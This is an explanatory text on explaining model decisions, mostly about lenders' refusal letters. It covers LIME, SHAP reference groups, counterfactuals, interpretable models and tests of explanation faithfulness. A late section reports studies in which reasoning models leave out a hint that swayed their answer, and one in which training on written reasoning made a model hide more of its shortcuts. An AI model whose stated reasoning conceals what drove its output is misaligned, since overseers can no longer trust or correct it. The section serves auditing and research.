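If the lender keeps its trees, it can use *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) to find out what mattered for one applicant. As *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) describes it, LIME samples data points, here made-up applicants, and gets the trees' prediction for each. It then fits a simple model, usually linear, to these predictions, giving more weight to the made-up applicants who most resemble the real one. If the simple model gives missed payments a large weight, LIME reports them as an important reason. The result depends on what counts as resembling the real applicant, because the trees may treat slightly different applicants quite differently.

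*SHAP* (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a game theory formula for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the applicant's three facts, and the payout is the difference between the model's prediction for her and its average prediction for a reference group. Upstart's *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices* describes how the company uses SHAP to generate the reasons in refusal notices.

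To divide up the gap, the program has to estimate what the trees would predict from only some of her inputs. The trees need all three, so a common version of SHAP fills in the missing ones with values from the reference group. For example, to estimate the effect of her debt ratio alone, the program gives everyone in the group her debt ratio, keeps their own missed payments and credit histories, and averages the predictions. The table shows invented averages for two possible reference groups.

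| Facts taken from the applicant | Reference group: all applicants | Reference group: approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 5% |
| Debt ratio | 12% | 12% |
| Missed payments | 13% | 9% |
| Short history | 9% | 6% |
| Debt ratio and missed payments | 18% | 17% |
| Debt ratio and short history | 13% | 14% |
| Missed payments and short history | 14% | 11% |
| All three | 20% | 20% |

With all applicants as the reference group, her debt ratio raises the prediction from 8% to 12% if the program adds it first, but from 14% to 20% if the program adds it last. The Shapley formula deals with this by averaging over every possible order:

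φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here φ(*i*) is the share that fact *i* receives, *n* is the number of facts, *S* is any set of facts that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of facts in it. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction in the table for a set *S*, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. Σ means adding up the results for every possible *S*, including the empty set. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*.

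Three facts have six possible orders. The debt ratio comes first in two of them and adds 4 points each time. When it comes second, it adds 5 points after missed payments and 4 points after short history. It comes last in the other two orders and adds 6 points each time. Its average over the six orders is 29/6, or 4.83 points. The same calculation gives 5.83 for missed payments and 1.33 for short history. The three shares add up to 12 points, the gap between her 20% and the group's 8%, and missed payments are the main reason for that gap.

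With three facts, the program has to consider eight sets. The bank's fraud detector has 87 inputs, which would make more than 10²⁶ sets, so SHAP software generally uses shortcuts or approximations.

### How the reference group changes the reason

If the lender compares her only with the applicants it approved, the shares change.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
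|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | 4.83 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 5.83 | 5 |
| Short history | 1.33 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 15 |

Her debt ratio is now the main reason, although neither the trees nor her circumstances have changed. Both calculations are correct. One explains why she looks riskier than applicants in general, and the other why she looks riskier than the people who got loans, whose debts tend to be much lower than hers.

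Blattner and Spiess point out that the official interpretations of US Regulation B let a lender compare a refused applicant with the average applicant, with applicants at or just above the passing score, or use another method that gives substantially similar results. With either reference group in the table, the notice to this applicant would mention debt and missed payments, but in a different order. A lender with 600 inputs that lists four reasons could easily drop one of them by changing the group.

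The European notice is more open to error, because it said, "Your missed payments had the largest effect." If that sentence came from SHAP, it would be true for only one of the two comparisons. The lender should include the comparison in the sentence, for example, "Compared with applicants we approved, your debts raised your estimated risk the most." It should also use one reference group for everyone and record the choice. Otherwise it could switch groups to get the least embarrassing reason for each refusal without writing anything false. *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring*, an online textbook chapter, says that most practitioners never specify the reference group.

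Approved applicants are probably the better comparison group for a refusal letter, since the applicant wants to know why the lender refused her and accepted others. An average over all applicants includes many people the lender also refused.

A scorecard has the same problem, because identifying which of her points was the "main" reason also requires a comparison. But the lender can send her the full points calculation, and she can check it whichever comparison the lender prefers.

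Approximate methods carry a further legal risk in the US. O'Shaughnessy notes that the CFPB warned, in a footnote to a 2022 circular it has since withdrawn, that explanations from "approximate models" might not meet Regulation B's accuracy requirement. That requirement still applies, and the simple model that LIME fits is such an approximate model.

### A counterfactual for the same applicant

A counterfactual explanation needs no reference group. A program searches for a small change to the applicant's facts that would bring her prediction below 10%. Suppose it finds that the trees would have predicted 9% with a somewhat lower debt ratio and fewer missed payments. The lender could write:

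> We would have approved your application if your debts had been 35% of your yearly income instead of 42% and you had missed one payment instead of three.

This is exactly true of the trees, and she can compare the figures with her own records. She couldn't have worked it out from the SHAP shares. Compared with approved applicants, her debt ratio is the main reason for the refusal, but the table shows that replacing it with theirs still leaves an average prediction of 11%. So if she took the main reason as advice, she might spend two years paying off debt and be refused again.

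As with the lender's formula, many counterfactuals are true at once. The trees might also have predicted 9% with a debt ratio of 22% and all three missed payments, so the lender has to decide which changes count as small. Rudin adds that the smallest change can differ between people, and that a counterfactual doesn't help anyone combine the prediction with information outside the database. For instance, if the applicant has just started a much better job, neither she nor the loan officer can tell from the letter how much that should matter.

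### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks people making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black-box ones. One of her arguments is that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matches the model in 90% of cases, a person reading it can't tell whether their own case is among the 10% where it is wrong.

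This resembles Rao's theorem and, like it, doesn't apply to counterfactuals. Rudin also points out that an explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history, in which case the linear model could predict the scores well using an input that COMPAS doesn't have.

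Other objections concern how people use a model they can't read. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it separately, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each person. If staff enter 1% of them wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a scorecard with three inputs.

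Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using only age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. This is a strong argument against buying a secret score, but it is weaker evidence about complex machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be an interpretable model if its owner published it.

Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. She expects equally good interpretable models to be common, because most datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. She offers this as a theory, so interpretable models still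 have to be tested to find out how accurate they are.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Rudin's own evidence includes a 2018 competition run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models did no worse than the others on this data. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team improved performance more by reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

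Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more widely in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They extensively tuned seven kinds of additive model and seven commonly used models, compared them on 20 tabular datasets, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Accuracy could still differ on some datasets, but a lender can't assume it will lose accuracy by choosing an interpretable model.

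The simplest models can perform much worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a model finds most members of each class with few false alarms. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, a popular method that combines many trees, on five datasets, but trailed it by 0.10 and 0.19 on the other two. The paper's own interpretable neural network came within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and trailed by 0.06 on the seventh. The network's designers reported this result, and "interpretable" is their description.

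The choice of interpretable model therefore matters, and a lender may not be able to make it in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines were the strongest overall, but for sorting cases into two classes, such as defaulting and repaying, the study found no reliable way to predict the best method from a dataset's characteristics, so a lender has to try several. Algorithms that search for especially small trees took about 100 times as long as ordinary ones, but the study capped each method at 300 seconds, so the extra computing is a minor expense for a bank. The analysts' time probably costs more, and Rudin concedes that interpretable models can take considerable effort to build.

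Models that are hard to interpret are also improving. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found in *TabArena* that the best results on 51 datasets generally came from combining many tuned versions of a model, and that combining different models worked better still. Such combinations are very hard to interpret. On small datasets the leaders were *tabular foundation models*, which learn from many other tables first and don't need separate training for each new one. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists several newer versions that TabArena now includes. Kruschel and colleagues published their comparison before these newer versions appeared, so it needs repeating. TabArena leaves out data in which conditions change over time, as they do for lenders when a recession starts.

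The most relevant figures for lending come from Blattner and Spiess, who worked with the US non-profit FinRegLab and used the credit records of several hundred thousand people. They measured accuracy by the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random defaulter than to a random person who repaid. This was 82.0% for an interpretable logistic regression and 87.1% for XGBoost. The gap is partly due to missing information rather than the form of the model, because the logistic regression used only 44 of the 652 available inputs. The study didn't include an additive model with all the inputs, which would have been a fairer comparison.

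Blattner and Spiess also found that the complex models generally produced smaller disparities between ethnic groups than the simple ones. The same caveat about inputs applies, but the finding complicates Rudin's position. If a readable model is worse at recognising people who would repay, some of the harm falls on the applicants it wrongly refuses, and a clear explanation of the refusal may matter little to them.

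### Images and text

A scorecard can't work directly on images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's alternative is a neural network that classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with typical parts of training pictures. For instance, the network identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing the bird's head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training pictures and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the calculation itself rather than a post-hoc explanation of it. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were based on.

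A user of this network can see which throats it matched, but not why it matched them. That may be enough for a birdwatcher, but a radiologist would want to know whether two patches of tissue match because of their shape or because the same scanner produced both images.

*Transparent AI* (2025) predicts that interpretable models will lose more accuracy on this kind of data, where thousands of values interact in subtle ways, than on simpler problems. The choice is even narrower for text, because no scorecard can read a customer's letter the way a large language model can. A lender can get around this by using both. The language model could extract facts from the letter, such as the date of a new job, and a scorecard could use them once the applicant or an officer has confirmed them. A person can spot a misread date without knowing how the language model came to misread it.

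### What post-hoc methods do well

Post-hoc methods are good for detecting when a model relies on the wrong features. Rudin describes a case in which Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of equipment. She thinks either an interpretable model or an explanation of the existing one would have revealed this. An explanation used this way can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because an engineer can test it. If it highlights the label in the corner of an image, the engineer can cover the label and see whether the predictions change, and a false alarm takes only an afternoon to rule out.

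Post-hoc explanations can also help a lender draft reasons for refusals. Blattner and Spiess tested this on 3,000 credit card applicants whom an XGBoost model would have refused with a 10% cut-off. Technology companies used their own tools to name four reasons for each refusal, and the researchers added free versions of LIME and SHAP. If the four reasons were the important ones, other applicants who closely resembled the refused person on those four facts should mostly have been refused too.

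| Source of the four reasons | Similar applicants approved, complex models | Similar applicants approved, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest increases in risk | 4% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 33% | 27% |

The best SHAP tools did very well on the complex models, while LIME was barely better than chance. SHAP tools that ranked facts by the size of their effect in either direction did worse than those that considered only increases in risk. This makes sense because a long record of on-time payments can have a large effect on a prediction without being a reason for refusing a loan.

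In another test, the researchers improved each of the four facts within realistic limits. When the best SHAP tools chose the facts, the complex models then approved 13% of refused applicants, compared with 2% when the facts were chosen at random. So the tools had found facts that mattered, but the decisions depended on hundreds of facts, and improving four rarely reversed a refusal.

Advice on how to get approved was harder still. For XGBoost, the companies' tools recommended an average of 62 changes per applicant, and only 36% of applicants would have been approved after making them. For logistic regression, an average of eight changes would have got 80% approved, though many of the changes were larger than any in the data. For about a third of applicants, the changes a tool recommended addressed none of the reasons it gave for the refusal. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice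 should therefore compute them separately.

Finding the cause of a problem doesn't always show how to fix it. Some tools correctly identified inputs behind disparities between ethnic groups, but removing a few of those inputs made the models less accurate without making them much fairer. Automated searches for a fairer model worked better.

These tests suggest that the tools can help with drafting, but they can't show that a tool found the true main reasons, because nobody knew what those were. The researchers also couldn't test whether the tools' output would make sense in a letter, because the credit bureau required them to hide what some of the inputs were. Zest AI, a credit-model vendor that took part, is more confident. Its *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) argues that science and law support the company's own method, and criticises the campaign for "so-called 'interpretable'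 models". Zest AI has an obvious interest in the answer, and the experiment it cites is its own. The results from Blattner and Spiess support the more modest claim that the better SHAP tools can produce a first draft, which someone at the lender then has to check.

### Choosing by use

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving on to an additive one, and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves the predictions. A lender making a high-stakes decision from a table of meaningful facts should therefore use an interpretable model unless a fair test shows that a complex one reduces mistakes enough to matter to the people affected. In a fair test, both models get the same inputs and the same tuning effort, and the lender decides beforehand how large a difference would justify the complex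 model.

The lender in the example should probably replace its trees with an additive model that has a curve for each input and a term for each pair of inputs. The trees use only three inputs, so this model could capture nearly everything they can. The lender could then give the applicant reasons taken from the calculation itself.

If the lender had 600 inputs and the complex model were clearly more accurate, it could keep that model and draft the reasons using SHAP with a fixed reference group, along with a counterfactual it had run through the model. It would also have to keep checking a sample of the letters against the model, and should weigh that work against the extra accuracy.

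For the bank's fraud detector, however, a quick post-hoc explanation is useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because the analyst can check the transaction herself before deciding whether to lift the block. Trials can show whether mammography software works, so the clinic needs post-hoc methods mainly to look for faults like reliance on the "portable" label. The form sorter can use whichever model sorts forms best, and an explanation is needed only when an engineer wants to find out why mortgage forms keep going to the car loan team.

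## Testing whether a post-hoc explanation can be relied on

A lender that uses SHAP to draft refusal letters can't compare the reasons in them with the true ones, because nobody knows the true main reasons for an output that hundreds of trees produced together. The lender can only test for properties that a good explanation should have. Failing such a test is a reason to distrust an explanation, but an explanation can pass several and still be wrong.

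### Randomising the model

An explanation should depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, and recomputed the maps at each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that explained how the original network recognised one should change a great deal.

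Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, and Guided GradCAM, which builds on it, each produced the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using a trained model. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it follows the tissue in the scan, but it would look the same if the network had learned nothing. GradCAM passed the test, as did the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output.

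Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. Explanations of these networks should differ from those of networks that learned from the real labels. With some methods, the signs of the attributions changed, but the shape of the object was still visible in the map, so someone glancing at it could mistake it for a real explanation.

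The lender can run this second test on its trees by shuffling the records of who repaid, training a second model on them, and generating letters from both models. If the letters gave the same reasons, the tool would be describing the applicants and not the model. This can happen with SHAP. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained one classifier to identify breast cancer with 96% accuracy and another on random labels, and their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

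Later work made the weight test look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when networks were trained to identify different objects in pictures containing several, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that any map that changes scores well on the test, so a method that drew random dots would score very well. It also reports that randomising a late layer of one common network left the network's outputs clearly correlated with the original ones. A faithful explanation ought to stay similar in that case, so it would score poorly.

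The test is still useful for estimating how much of an explanation comes from training. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines neural networks that plan delivery routes. For one type of network, disturbing the location the explanation ranked first changed the decision only about 1.7 times as often in the trained network as in a random one. For the other types, the ratio was at least 3.5. So part of what the explanation highlighted in the first type came from the network's design rather than its training.

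### Removing the inputs

A more direct test is to remove the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and see how the output changes. In a *deletion test*, researchers remove inputs in the order of their attributions and compare the effect with removing them in random order. An *insertion test* starts with all inputs removed and puts them back. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies both tests to 30 series of sales figures drawn at random from 174,685. The attribution method it tested did far better than random order on both, and the result held across five different draws of the background data.

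The lender can run a similar test on the refused applicant. If it replaces her debt ratio with those of approved applicants, her prediction falls from 20% to an average of 11%. If it replaces her missed payments instead, the average is 14%, and if it replaces her credit history, 17%. SHAP ranked the three facts in the same order, so its explanation passes. SHAP also passes if the lender uses all applicants as the reference group, although missed payments then come first in both SHAP's ranking and the test. The lender can therefore use the test to confirm that each ranking is right for its reference group, but not to decide which comparison belongs in the letter.

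Removing inputs can also create cases unlike anything in the training data. If the program combines one person's two-month credit history with another's twelve missed monthly payments, it creates an applicant who couldn't exist, and the model's prediction for her may mean very little. Binder and colleagues note the same problem with images, which look unnatural after researchers cover or blur parts of them.

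Tests of importance should also check direction, since a refusal letter cites facts as counting against the applicant. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP's attributions for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of changing those features. SHAP's importance ratings correlated modestly (0.26 to 0.28) with the size of the effects, but the direction SHAP gave had no significant relation to the actual direction. A language model's internal features are a much harder case than three facts about a borrower, but the result shows that a method can roughly identify which features matter while giving no useful information about the direction of their effects.

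### Comparing methods

Deletion tests don't always separate good methods from bad ones. In the delivery study, three methods scored almost identically even though they highlighted different kinds of information. Someone with explanations from two of these methods couldn't use the scores to choose between them.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. One recalled an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against refusal.

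The researchers turned these concerns into measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top inputs that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* counts only the shared inputs that are in the same position. Suppose SHAP ranks the refused applicant's facts as missed payments, debt ratio and short history, while LIME swaps the first two. Feature agreement is then 3 out of 3, but rank agreement is only 1 out of 3. Other measures also consider the direction of each input's effect.

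Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to data about defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 inputs, and disagreed severely on news articles, where rank agreement was mostly below 10%. On photographs, LIME and SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, but two methods that score individual pixels had a rank correlation of 0.001.

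High feature agreement can mislead when there are few inputs. Any two lists of five inputs out of seven must have at least three in common, and random lists would share 3.6 on average. The measures that also compare order and direction are more informative for a refusal letter.

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, most of whom had used such methods, and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. SHAP was the most popular choice. People often said they preferred a method because of its theory, because it was newer, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find faults, because an explanation that reveals a fault will usually look wrong. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb and about a third had no way of resolving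 them. Only two said they would measure which explanation fitted the model better.

Newer studies of credit data find partial agreement between explanation methods. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), LIME and SHAP share six of their top ten inputs on the same loan data, only one more than two random lists of ten out of 20 would share on average. *XALIGN* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that several methods gave similar patterns for the main inputs, such as loan length and size. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a model from 32,581 loan applications and found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs out of 17, but only one of their top three. LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP. A lender that gives only a few reasons in each letter could therefore tell applicants quite different things depending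 on which method it used.

LIME and SHAP can disagree without either being wrong, because LIME describes how the model behaves for inputs close to the applicant's, whereas SHAP compares her with a reference group. When they disagree, it is probably most sensible to look at the case more closely, for instance by changing the disputed input and running the model again. Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that the explanation is right, since they can share a weakness.

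### Comparing models

Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decisions. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets and used SHAP to explain cases that all five classified the same way. In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons between two models, SHAP's rankings of the inputs for the two models had a correlation below 0.5. In one comparison, for defendants whom both models classified as high-risk, the main factor was prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

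The paper also compares XGBoost with itself, using different random seeds, and finds perfect agreement. XGBoost makes no random choices at its default settings, so the two models may have been identical, which weakens this evidence. But the disagreement between trees and logistic regression appeared in nearly every dataset.

Two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons, so SHAP explanations that disagree may each be faithful to their own model. The applicant needs to know why the lender's model refused her, even if another model would have weighed her debts differently. The disagreement is a serious problem for someone using the explanations to learn why people default, because the answer could depend on which model an analyst chose.

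*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that this problem is unavoidable when inputs are closely correlated. Suppose the lender records both total debt and monthly repayments, which nearly always rise and fall together. One accurate model may rely mostly on total debt and another, equally accurate, mostly on repayments. The correct ranking of the two inputs then differs between the models, so any single ranking will misdescribe at least one of them. The lender can get around this by not ranking the two inputs against each other. It could write "your level of debt" to mean both, which would probably also be clearer to the applicant.

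### Checking what people infer from an attribution

People often draw conclusions from an attribution that it doesn't support. An applicant who learns from SHAP that her debts added 12 percentage points to her predicted risk will naturally assume that paying off some debt would lower that risk. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this inference may be no better than a guess.

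Two hypothetical models use only the debt ratio, and everyone in the reference group has debts equal to 20% of their income.

| Debt ratio | Risk predicted by model A | Risk predicted by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference group) | 8% | 8% |
| 36% | 15% | 24% |
| 42% (the applicant) | 20% | 20% |

SHAP attributes the same amount to the debt ratio in both models, 20 − 8 = 12 points. But if the applicant reduces her debts to 36% of her income, her predicted risk falls under model A and rises under model B. She can't learn from the attribution which will happen, because SHAP calculates it from only the first and last rows.

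The theorem applies to methods with two properties. *Completeness* means that the shares add up to the gap between the prediction and the reference group's average. *Linearity* means that if the effects of the inputs add up, each input gets the share it would get in a model of its own. SHAP and integrated gradients, a common method for neural networks, have both properties.

Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether a model behaves like A or like B near the applicant. Let *sensitivity* be the chance that they correctly recognise a model like B, and *specificity* the chance that they correctly recognise one like A, each in the worst case. The theorem is that

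specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and always answering "B", regardless of the model, gives 100% sensitivity and 0% specificity. No way of reading the attributions can bring the sum of the two above 100%. The proof relies on changing the model's predictions far from the applicant. Her attribution also depends on predictions for the reference group, which can be adjusted freely, so for any behaviour near her and any attribution, there is a model with both.

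This requires a model flexible enough to take such shapes, as neural networks usually are. It doesn't apply to the lender's simple formula with fixed weights, where a positive weight on debt always means that more debt raises the risk. The proof doesn't directly cover trees, whose predictions change in steps, but trees could easily produce both columns of the table. A lender could rule out model B by requiring that higher debts never reduce the predicted risk. The applicant would then know which way to change her debt, but from that requirement rather than from the SHAP figure.

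A worst-case theorem is weak evidence about typical models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because they measure the model's behavior near the case being explained, but no method was reliable across all the experiments.

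These results suggest that SHAP can be useful for credit. In the tests by Blattner and Spiess, improving the facts chosen by the best SHAP tools got more refused applicants approved than improving random ones. The two studies used different models and asked different questions. A lender can't assume that its model resembles either, so it has to run the test itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend simply querying the model instead. To find out whether lower debts would help, the lender can enter a debt ratio of 36% and read off the prediction. Broader questions take more queries. For example, if the output can't jump suddenly, about 20,000 queries would be enough to detect whether small changes in ten inputs noticeably affect it, more than 90% of the time and without false alarms. A computer can usually run that many queries quickly on a credit model.

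Querying the model still doesn't show what determined its inputs. Pratama and Tseng's data included a loan grade, which already reflected the applicant's record with the credit bureau. Their model relied heavily on the grade, while an earlier default ranked sixteenth of the 17 inputs in importance. A letter that cited the grade and left out the default would describe the model correctly but could mislead an applicant whose default caused her poor grade.

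### When the explainer benefits from the choice

Everything so far assumes that the person producing the explanation wants it to be right. Bordt and colleagues argue that this is often false when the law demands explanations. An engineer and a doctor improving a diagnostic tool have the same goal, so an explanation that exposes a fault helps them both. But a bank that refuses a loan benefits from an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

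The bank can choose between explanations without lying, because many explanations fit the same decision. Bordt and colleagues identify several choices that affect the result: the explanation method, its settings, the reference data, and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where they agreed. On the loan data from the disagreement study, a typical complex model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. An outsider would struggle to show that the bank had picked the wrong explanation, because there is no single correct one to compare it with. People can also manipulate explanations deliberately.

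Bordt and colleagues then consider giving an independent examiner access to the model. To check that the explanations are related to the decisions, she must be able to submit test cases and see the results. But then she no longer needs the explanations, because she can test directly whether, for example, the model treats similar men and women differently. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are pointless or even harmful when interests conflict. If society is unwilling to give a firm this much discretion, they say, it has to forbid black-box models. They expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that had tested this when interests conflict.

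This is a strong argument against relying on explanations to find discrimination, but a weaker one against giving them to applicants, who can't query the model. A letter explaining the decision can show an applicant that the lender counted someone else's missed payments against them. An examiner would never find that error by testing the model on a thousand invented applicants.

Rules can also limit the lender's choice of explanations without identifying a single correct one. A regulator could require the lender to fix its explanation method and reference group in advance. The lender could still choose a favourable method at the start, but it couldn't switch methods to justify a particular refusal.

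Under these conditions, some parts of a letter are more reliable than others. The lender's records can confirm the facts it used, the prediction and the cut-off, and anyone with access to the model can run it to check a counterfactual. The lender has the most freedom in choosing the "main reason", so an applicant should probably treat that as the least reliable part.

### Reasons that language models give

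A growing number of systems use a language model to turn attributions into readable text. Pratama and Tseng tried this by giving a small model the four most important factors for each applicant, with the direction of each, and telling it to describe them without adding anything.

In one audited case, a credit model predicted a 94% chance of default for a 34-year-old with an income of $92,000 who had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The language model's explanation was fluent, but it gave his age, his income, the purpose of the loan and the fact that he rented his home as reasons for the high risk. According to the attributions, the first three had lowered his risk. The explanation never mentioned the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. One case can't show how often this happens, and larger language models may well do better, but it does show that careful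 instructions don't guarantee an explanation that matches the attributions.

Pratama and Tseng recommend three automatic checks on the finished text: that every factor it mentions was among those supplied, that it states each factor's direction correctly, and that it includes the most important factor. If the text fails, the lender can send a standard letter instead. These checks only ensure that the letter matches the attributions, so the lender still needs to test whether the attributions match the model.

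When a language model makes the recommendation itself and writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have used something it left out. Researchers test for this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%.

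Both models are now old, and the results vary with the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment, using only one kind of hint, in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length. It also cites evidence that models' reasoning is often unfaithful in ordinary use, without planted hints, and that some models leave out key factors much more than others.

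*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, against the usual interpretation, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible up to a point, since a loan officer who reads a colleague's note and then finds real problems in the file may give reasons she acted on without mentioning the note. But if she wouldn't have refused the loan without the note, her explanation leaves out the most important part. So the hint test is fair for checking whether the stated reasons are complete, though it may be too strict for checking whether they played any part in the decision.

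Training can make a model's stated reasoning less complete. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that one training run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, and that the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A lender that trained a model until the model's stated reasons satisfied the compliance department could cause a similar problem without noticing.

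A lender using such a model can adapt the hint test by rerunning past applications after changing one fact that should be irrelevant, such as the applicant's first name. If some recommendations change and the reasoning never mentions the name, the lender can't use that reasoning to show why the model refused anyone.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. Under the EU's AI Act, a loan officer should be able to notice and overrule a bad prediction. Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation makes her more likely to do so.

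The most informative experiments include an AI that is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with an image showing which areas had influenced it. These explanations were supposed to help clinicians notice bad advice, but they mostly failed to do so when the model was deliberately biased. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

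A review of clinical studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% once they also saw a saliency map. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. The surgeons saw the AI's prediction only after reading without it, so some of the first increase may have come from taking a second look.

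Explanations did help in other experiments. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examines people without medical training who interpreted radiology reports. In some tasks, both the participants and the AI were wrong at first, and participants moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation for the AI's mistake. The explanation seems to have made them reconsider their reasoning. A lender would hope for the same effect, but a loan officer who reads hundreds of files a week may be less willing to stop and think than someone reading a few reports for a study.

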